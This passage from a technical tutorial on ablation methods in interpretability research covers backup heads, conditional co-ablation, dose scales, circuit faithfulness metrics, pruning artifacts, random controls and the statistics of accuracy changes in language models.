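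These results changed the view of backup heads as spares. On general text, some of the heads labelled "backup" also copy names in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda speculate that such heads respond to a signal that a task is unfinished, and that the name movers normally remove this signal by finishing the task first. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Conditional co-ablation

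Gong and colleagues use the ablation itself to find the heads that compensate. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then follows these steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head as well and measure the change from step 3.
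5. Score each head by the change in step 4 minus the change in step 2.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so tokens the model would never choose count for little. Applying the same subtraction to accuracy in the invented example, with A as the primary set, would give B a score of 54 − 1 = 53. C would score 0 if ablating it lowered accuracy by 3 points in both conditions.

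Gong and colleagues prove that the second condition is sometimes necessary. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation in the intact model, and ablating either one has no effect, so measuring each head separately in that model cannot distinguish them. The method needs only two runs per head plus two shared runs, whereas testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 runs.

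To test the method, they checked how highly it ranked the eight known backup heads among the 141 heads outside the primary set. They report the AUC, the probability that a random backup head scores higher than a random other head. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Effect of zeroing it after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
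| The second effect minus the first | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it looks, because backup heads are rare. On average, each backup head ranks below about eight of the 133 other heads, and only four of the top eight heads are known backups. The gain also depends on what replaces the ablated output. With mean ablation, the simple ranking already reaches 0.753 and the conditional ranking reaches 0.974.

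The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads at a similar depth that did similar damage when ablated. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40. They also tested whether the backup heads' response supports the answer. With the name movers ablated, they held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they did the same to the method's own top eight heads, and by an average of 0.27 for random heads.

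The test is partly circular, because the original researchers identified the backup heads by how they responded when the name movers were ablated. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list, without ablating anything, of five heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. The AUC for these was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations. Three of the five were also on the original list, so the second list only partly resolves the circularity.

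There is less evidence from other circuits, which have no list of known backups. In twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head provided, although the correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve tests.

A more basic difficulty is that the researcher has to supply the primary set. In the invented example, neither A nor B stands out when ablated alone, so single ablations give no reason to start with either. A large direct effect but a small ablation effect would be a better clue.

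### The dose scale

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensation is already present before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

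They place every replacement value on one scale. Let a be the neuron's normal value on a statement, a′ its value on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. Overwriting the neuron with the value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 when v is the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when v is the partner's value. The head from the earlier example, which outputs 9 on class A and 11 on class B, shows where the usual ablations fall:

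| Replacement | Dose on a class A input | Dose on a class B input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (10) | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled (9) | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled (11) | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | +10 | −10 |

Only mean ablation removes the signal here. Resampling leaves the signal unchanged on half of the inputs and reverses it on the rest. Zeroing pushes the signal far beyond its normal range.

In real components, the midpoint differs from pair to pair. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference set contains both classes equally, but the dose can be large when a pair's two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues saw doses as large as 5.1. When they mean-ablated two name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs with one head and 8% with the other.

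They then set the core neurons to several doses and measured what each later component contributed to the verdict. A component's contribution is how far the right verdict's lead falls when its value is swapped for the one it takes on the partner statement. Between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

A component's "own" value is its contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40, so its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and close to 0 at a dose of −1.

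According to Ahmad and colleagues, this neuron lowers support for the right verdict in proportion to the core's signal, so it does so less as the signal weakens. A researcher who removed the signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might mistake this weaker opposition for active compensation. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ counterweights and those with a positive γ relays.

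Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. A component that switched on at a threshold would have stayed flat and then jumped. But a curve through the same three points predicted responses at the new doses considerably better than the line did, so the evidence is stronger for a smooth response than for an exactly linear one.

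In GPT-2 small, they varied the dose of two name movers and examined ten later heads. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a head already known for suppressing names that the model is about to predict. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backup heads' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, which also suggests a gradual response.

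The two studies differ on the sixth head in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues couldn't distinguish its γ from zero. Both results may be right, since the first study removed three name movers, the second altered two, and they measured different effects. Whether a head counts as a backup evidently depends on the test.

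Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments cover one kind of judgement, read from a single token, and they don't know whether the law holds when a model writes longer answers. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law may not describe a zero ablation that lands far outside the range. LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's signal for its opposite instead of deleting it. They also acknowledge that some components may have no response in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, as a perfectly dormant backup would.

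### When to ablate jointly and when to vary the dose

Ablating head A alone is enough to show that a model can do a task without it. To claim that A is unimportant, the researcher should also ablate it together with the heads most likely to replace it. These include heads with attention patterns similar to A's, heads with large direct effects, and heads that score highly when A is the primary set in conditional co-ablation. As a control, the researcher should ablate A with an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

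Varying the dose is useful when the claim is about how another component responds, for example that it "takes over", or when zero, mean and resample ablation disagree. The researcher needs paired inputs and at least the doses 1, 0 and −1, with some in between to reveal a threshold. If the task has no natural pairs, reducing the component's output in steps gives a rougher version of the same test. For an ordinary ablation on paired inputs, it also helps to report how often the dose fell outside −1 to 1.

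If the researcher has done neither, a large fall in performance is still evidence that the ablation removed or disrupted something the model needed, since compensation would normally have made the fall smaller. A small fall shows only that the rest of the model can do the task under that replacement. It doesn't show that the intact model made no use of the component, or that removing another component as well would be safe. In the invented example, the model scores 94% without A and 94% without B, but an engineer who relied on those two results to delete both heads would be left with a model that scores 40%.

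## When nearly everything outside a circuit is ablated

Researchers can also keep a small circuit, ablate everything else, and check whether one behaviour remains. They usually report the result as faithfulness, the share of the intact model's task score that the circuit reproduces.

### Calculating faithfulness

Suppose an intact model gives the right name a logit 3.0 higher than the wrong one on the Mary and John task. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the difference falls to 2.4. The simplest measure of faithfulness is the ratio of these differences, 2.4/3.0, or 80%.

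This version ignores what the model would score with no circuit at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtract that baseline:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (intact − everything ablated)

If the right name still leads by 0.6 when every component is ablated, faithfulness is 1.8/2.4, or 75%.

Researchers often also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this completeness. On its scale, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task. Backup heads complicate this test, since they may preserve the behaviour even if the intact model relied on the circuit.

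### How the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested three published circuits in different ways.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component, such as a head, and an edge is the connection that carries one component's output to one later component. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of them receives. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes the name circuit in GPT-2 small as a set of edges but tests it by ablating nodes. The test used mean ablation and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit needed it. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's lead for the right name over the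 wrong one.

Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Ablate outside components at every position, and keep the circuit at every position | Lower |
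| Average over more prompts to get the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the intact model does. The ablation has probably removed components that reduce this preference, so the circuit is not an accurate copy of the model.

The last row concerns only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the right name leads by 1 and 4 on two prompts in the intact model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Both averages are 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The separate ratios are 300% and 50%, which average 175%. In the real data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

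Changing the replacement had its largest effect on a circuit for sports facts in Pythia-2.8B. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues switched from mean ablation to resampling, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The resampled activations came from prompts that each named a player of a different sport, so they inserted evidence for a wrong answer. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute their study.

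### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that tests can disagree like this without any of them being wrong, because the replacement partly determines what the circuit has to do. If the replacements are mean activations from prompts about names, the circuit may only have to choose the right name, whereas with zeroing it also has to work out that the answer is a name.

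They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the position number, which is the same in every input. Resampling puts the same number back, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zeroing removes the number and the program fails. Earlier researchers had used zeroing to define the correct circuit but resampling to search for it, and their three search methods seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and ablated edges throughout, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

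This reply explains the differences between replacements better than it explains the rest of the table. If a researcher claims that particular edges at particular positions are enough, the test should ablate all the others. Ablating whole nodes instead tests a different circuit from the one claimed.

### Benchmarks with fixed choices

*MIB* fixes the task, the paired inputs that supply replacement values, and the formula for faithfulness. It also tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that researchers can't pick the size that gives the best result. It reports two scores, the area under the curve of faithfulness against size and the average distance between faithfulness and 1. The second also penalises circuits that score higher than the intact model. A contest described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted both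 scores.

Fixing the choices makes methods comparable, but it also favours methods that make the same choices. On the name task in GPT-2 small, one fast search method had an average distance of 0.03 when it searched with paired inputs, which the benchmark's test also uses. The distance was 0.29 when it searched with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected the search with paired inputs to do best because it most resembles the test.

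In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average area of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. They point out that faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes can make up for poor circuits at others. Large circuits also dominate the area. A random ordering of components scores about 0.25 just from circuits between half the model and all of it.

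They therefore add a second measure, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. With this measure, an exaggerated lead on one prompt can't make up for a wrong answer on another. But the measure ignores how strongly the circuit prefers its answer, so it can't show whether the circuit reproduces the intact model's confidence.

### Smaller circuits with optimal constants

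Li and Janson applied their optimal constants to circuits as well as to single components. They fitted one constant for each component and used it on every ablated edge leaving that component. At the same time, their program searched for the edges to keep. On the name task, the best circuits of 1,000 edges had the following loss gaps:

| Replacement outside the circuit | Loss gap with optimal constants, compared with this method |
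|---|---|
| Paired counterfactual | 32% lower |
| Mean | 62% lower |
| Resample | 88% lower |

The advantage was even larger for smaller circuits. Optimal constants therefore allow a smaller circuit to reach the same loss. This fits the earlier finding that much of the damage from other replacements comes from misleading values.

Li and Janson also compared these circuits with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss gap 29% lower than the hand-built one on the name task, and 42% lower on the task of completing a later year. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built ones had gaps 84–85% lower on the first task and 70–84% lower on the second. Li and Janson conclude that optimal ablation gives a fairer assessment, because careful study of the mechanism should already have found most of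 the important parts. That argument depends on how good the hand-built circuits are, and Miller and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about at least one of them.

The search method also has a large effect on the size of the circuit found. With paired counterfactuals, Li and Janson's search found a circuit of 385 edges that did as well as a circuit about twice that size found by an older method. A better search finds smaller circuits that pass the test, but it also has more chances to find combinations of edges that work only because the other edges were ablated.

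### How pruning can manufacture a working circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to isolate the parts needed for simple tasks. The resulting circuits were often easy to understand. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated this work with two-layer models trained on short stories. It also found small, readable circuits but questioned whether the intact models used them.

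In one test, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a sentence about a boy, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one about a girl. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single numbers inside the model) with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to find, but pruning could still produce a behaviour that training gave the model no reason to learn.

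Another test used prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right pronoun refers to the first person. The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by reading the first name or by reading the second name and choosing the opposite gender. The intact model was right on 89% of these prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it couldn't have relied on the second strategy. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, and many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

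The replication also found nodes that changed roles. One node tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not at the final token of the intact model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attended to the name attended equally to every token. The head still worked because the pruned circuit kept only values that were large on names and small elsewhere.

The LayerNorm rescaling that contributes to self-repair causes part of the problem. Suppose pruning shrinks the size of the residual stream from 10 to 2, and the part that supports the right answer from 3 to 0.6. LayerNorm divides by the size, which gives 0.3 in both cases, so the final score stays the same even though support has fallen by 80%. Fixing the LayerNorm scale at its value in the intact model led to much larger circuits. This improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it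 in another, so it is not a complete solution.

This is good evidence that low loss and a readable circuit aren't enough. It is weaker evidence against the original circuits, because the replication zeroed the discarded nodes while the original study set them to their means. The replication's author suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits but required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results also don't count against training models with sparse weights, since the fault lies in the pruning.

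### An adversarial check

Another explanation, from one reply to the replication, is that a search can discard components that matter but cancel each other out. Suppose the kept circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2. Outside the circuit, component A adds 3 to the lead and component B subtracts 3.

| Components ablated outside the circuit | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
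| B only | 5 |
| A only | −1 |

The standard test ablates both A and B and gives a faithfulness of 100%. But if A and B were irrelevant, ablating only one would also leave the answer unchanged.

The reply therefore suggests using an adversary, a program that searches for the worst case, to choose which discarded components to ablate and which to restore. The circuit stays fixed. With 100 discarded components there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so the program uses gradient ascent to find one that makes the loss as high as possible. In the example, it would ablate A and restore B.

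Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this check into a method for dividing a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token. The adversary may then fully or partly ablate the others, and training penalises any resulting change in the model's output. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces mattered at a typical token.

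The finished decomposition withstood a weak adversary much better than a strong one:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A divergence of 0.83 nats is already substantial, and after 160 steps almost nothing of the original predictions can remain. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, because a powerful adversary could break even a correct circuit by combining many small, unrelated effects. They limit this by making the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, but nobody has established how strong an adversary a good circuit should survive. Researchers who use the check should report the number of search steps and the adversary's restrictions with the result.

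### The loss-recovered score

A similar problem of scale affects sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a few features. To test one, researchers replace the activations with the rebuilt version and measure the loss on ordinary text. Whatever the features fail to capture is lost. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual score in a form equivalent to this:

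loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − rebuilt loss) / (zero-ablation loss − intact loss)

Suppose the intact model's loss is 3.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0, and using the rebuilt activations gives 3.3. The score is 8.7/9.0, or 96.7%, but perplexity has risen from 20.1 to 27.1, an increase of 35%.

The score is high because zeroing the residual stream is such a bad baseline that almost any reconstruction does better. If the baseline loss were 4.0 instead of 12.0, the same autoencoder would score 70%. Researchers should therefore report all three losses. *SAEBench* (2025) includes loss recovered as a measure, but treats a good balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features as necessary but not sufficient.

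Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, suggest stating the loss as the amount of compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% against the zero-ablation baseline, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues got the equivalent compute by finding the point on their model's own training curve where the loss first reached that of the damaged model. The table below gives their losses and compute figures. The loss-recovered column is calculated assuming a zero-ablation loss of 12.0.

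| Version of the model | Loss | Perplexity | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces kept, small remainder dropped | 2.72 | 15.2 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 17.1 | 98.6% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 20.5 | 96.7% | 8.0% |

The last two columns differ so much because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the final small improvements take most of the compute. Equivalent compute makes a small increase in loss easier to interpret, but calculating it requires a training curve or a reliable estimate of one. Comparisons between models also assume that their developers used compute about equally efficiently. Because equivalent compute is based on average loss, it can hide the fact that a single ability has disappeared, as perplexity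 can. A model needn't have the same skills as an earlier checkpoint with the same loss.

### What a passing circuit supports

A high faithfulness score supports the claim that the kept parts are sufficient to produce the measured answer on prompts like those tested, when the researcher supplies the stated replacement values everywhere else. If those values are task averages, the circuit's success depends partly on them.

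A circuit's score doesn't show that it is the only circuit for the task, or that the intact model uses it in the same way. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a search that penalised reusing edges and found two circuits for the name task in GPT-2. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Each chose the right name 100% of the time when everything outside it was zeroed.

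Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the intact model, but their companion test leaves room for another explanation. When they removed the first circuit and kept all the other edges, accuracy was 46.2%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though the remaining edges included 93% of the second circuit. The second circuit may need the edges it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the model is ablated. Their search also favoured circuits whose removal destroyed the behaviour, so the test result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

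Comparing a circuit with random ones of the same size is a useful test but an easy one to pass, because a search adjusts its choice repeatedly until the score is good, while a random set is drawn only once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat each of 100 random sets of edges. Running the same search on a nonsense task is a stricter control, because it shows how good a score the search can reach even when the task is meaningless. Prompts that separate the intended rule from a shortcut, like those with two people of the same gender, test whether the circuit follows the same rule as the model.

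A passing score is also a poor guide to which components an engineer can delete. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit that recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests when researchers patched in activations from paired inputs. Under a harder ablation that isolated the circuit, the model shifted towards compliance. In a separate pruning test of ten ways to rank components, rankings with higher faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). One ranking that scored well on faithfulness kept only 57.1% of the original accuracy.

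## Supporting a claim that a component matters

Removing almost any part of a model does some harm, so a fall in a score after an ablation is weak evidence that the ablated part matters for the task. Researchers also need to know how much the score falls when they ablate other parts, and how much scores on other tasks fall when they ablate this one. To claim that a model still works after an ablation, they need to show that it can't have lost more than a stated amount of performance.

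### Matched random controls

A matched random control ablates randomly chosen components, equal in number and type to the set under study, with the same kind of replacement. The components should also come from the same layers, because ablations reduce performance much more in some layers than in others. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives an extreme example from the model OLMoE. Ablating heads that seemed to continue sequences, mostly in the first layer, lowered accuracy at continuing sequences by 2 percentage points, while ablating matched random heads in the first layer lowered it by 43. A 40-point drop from ablating any set of heads in that layer would therefore be weak evidence of what those heads do.

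Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose ablation did the most harm on 100 copying prompts, then tested them on another 100. Reusing the first 100 would have exaggerated the heads' importance, because some heads score highly on a particular sample by luck. On the new prompts, ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected five. None of 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412.

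These controls needed almost no extra compute, because Huang measured each of the 144 heads once and then averaged the results for different sets of five. But the averages don't measure the effect of ablating all five heads together, which can differ because heads can substitute for one another. A claim about a whole set also requires ablating whole random sets for comparison.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show why one random set is not enough. They studied 12 sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, selected for attending to the relevant part of an image. They then forced each set to attend to a chosen region and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while single random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and +0.84. A researcher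 who used only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads were much better or much worse than random, depending on which set they drew.

Kadir and Sonntag instead ranked each selected set among many random ones:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Here R is the number of random sets and b is how many of them scored at least as high as the selected set. The smallest possible p is 0.17 with 5 random sets, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* used three to five random trials, which can reveal a large gap but are too few for p to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

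Redirecting the attention of the selected sets of heads did not work significantly better than redirecting that of random sets. But completely blocking attention to the image in two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, compared with almost nothing for 250 random sets. So the model needed the heads in those two sets.

Random damage also grows with the size of the set. Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed different shares of the units they had selected for grammar and compared the loss of accuracy with that from random units:

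| Share of units zeroed | Loss from selected units, in points | Loss from random units, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The larger ablation did more harm but provides weaker evidence about the selected units, since random units account for 84% of the same loss.

### Testing every ablation on every task

Heads that matter more than randomly chosen heads for one task may matter just as much for every other task. Researchers can check this by running each ablation on each task and tabulating the results. The figures here are invented and show accuracy changes in percentage points.

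| Heads ablated | Addition | Capitals | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | −40 | −2 | −1 |
| Set B | −3 | −35 | −2 |
| Set C | −38 | −33 | −30 |
| Random sets, average | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Ablating set C harms performance on every task in the table. A researcher who tested only addition would wrongly think that sets A and C had similar roles.

The results for set A could still mean only that addition is more fragile than the other tasks. Ablating set B rules this out, because it harms recall of capitals and barely affects addition. Neuropsychologists use the term double dissociation for this pattern, in which damage to each of two parts impairs a different task and spares the other. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

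*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to 46 tasks in six models. For each task, the researchers ablated the neurons most selective for it and tested the model on the other 45, which gives 2,070 pairs. Ablating neurons selected for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. For formal reasoning, the figures were 32.0% and 3.0%. Together, these results show a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. Leaving out the task used to select the neurons makes the result more convincing, because the neurons had to matter for related tasks too.

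Huang's five heads did not pass this kind of test. Ablating them harmed copying by 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, but ablating random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large often enough to give p = 0.078. In a rerun with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The heads clearly matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to copying.

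Even a clear double dissociation doesn't show that a model has a separate module for each task because, as *Systemic neuropsychology* points out, networks can produce one without having separable parts. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 example in which graded damage to a small network caused opposite deficits.

A component may also serve a more general purpose than the tests suggest. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, researchers removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran video games. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game. Even the transistors that only one game needed carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Similarly, set A might process digits wherever they appear, which a test on dates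 or prices could reveal.

### Circuits that are necessary but not specific

Li and Subramani used both kinds of comparison on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used an attribution method to estimate how much each component affected the answer, and listed the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then zeroed the circuit and tested the model on 200 new items. They repeated the procedure with a different attribution method, and with individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks.

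Their formula for necessity includes a matched random control:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 90% when intact, 81% without the control components and 36% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (81 − 36)/90, or 0.5. Guessing can distort this figure, as it can raw retention. Gemma-2-2B scored 64% on Boolean logic, where guessing between true and false gives 50% accuracy. Even if ablating the circuit reduced the model to guessing and ablating the control did no harm, necessity would be only (64 − 50)/64, or 0.22.

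To measure specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop on the task without its own circuit − average drop on the same task without another task's circuit

If performance on addition falls by 54 points without its own circuit and by an average of 52 without other tasks' circuits, the gap is 2 points. The table gives averages over models and tasks for the two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The last column shows how much of a typical prompt's list belonged to the task's circuit (the median across models and tasks).

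| Parts and method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap in points, zero ablation | Gap in points, mean ablation | Share of list in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

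Ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG did far more damage than ablating the control, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much. Neuron circuits were much more specific but inconsistent, because most of the neurons that seemed important for one prompt did not belong to the circuit for the task. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary and John task left accuracy unchanged.

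The conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced each output with its average over altered prompts for the same task. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features had almost the same specificity as neurons and only slightly better consistency.

The size of the circuits probably explains part of the low specificity. On addition, the average EAP-IG list included all 28 MLP blocks of Llama-3.2-3B and about 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. A model without most of its MLP blocks may fail at every task, whichever one the circuit came from. Llama also had no MLP blocks left outside the addition circuit, so the random control can't have matched the type of every component, and the necessity measured for that circuit may be too high.

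Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that two circuits did not share, which partly answers the objection about size. For the addition circuit, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five circuits, it harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Smaller sets of components can be specific to one task, as with the five mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

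The choice of attribution method also strongly affects which components a circuit includes. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had only 23% of their combined components in common, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A set of components can therefore be necessary without being the only necessary set. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result in Mamba-2, which isn't a transformer. Two sets of heads with few members in common both supported the same behaviour, and the heads they shared did not account for all the effect.

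### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show survival

Suppose an ablated model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong that the intact model got right, and 4 right that the intact model got wrong, so its accuracy is 6 points lower. A one-sided McNemar test gives p = 0.09, the probability that at least 10 of the 14 changes would be losses if losses and gains were equally likely. This is not significant at the usual threshold, but the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 13. A sample of 100 questions is therefore too small to determine whether the model still works.

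Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how to calculate this uncertainty when both models answer the same questions. Count an item as +1 if its answer changes from right to wrong, −1 if it changes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average is the loss in accuracy. If losses and gains are equally common, the variance for each item is simply the flip rate, so

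95% interval = measured loss ± 1.96 × √(flip rate / number of items)

If an ablation changes whether the model is correct on 10% of 500 items, with no net change in accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is plus or minus 2.8 points. With 2,000 items it is plus or minus 1.4 points, because quadrupling the number of items halves the interval. If a researcher treated the scores before and after ablation as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval for 500 items would be about plus or minus 6.2 points at 50% accuracy.

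Some flips come from rounding errors rather than the ablation. Kübler and colleagues note that these errors can make the same model give different answers on different hardware or in different batches. Running the intact model twice shows how many flips to expect from them.

To support a claim that a model still works after an ablation, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, then show that the true loss is probably smaller. A common standard is that the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss must lie below that margin. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong with no net change in accuracy, the upper end is 2.3 percentage points for a test of 500 items and 1.2 for 2,000. The 500-item test can therefore support a margin of 3 points but not 2.

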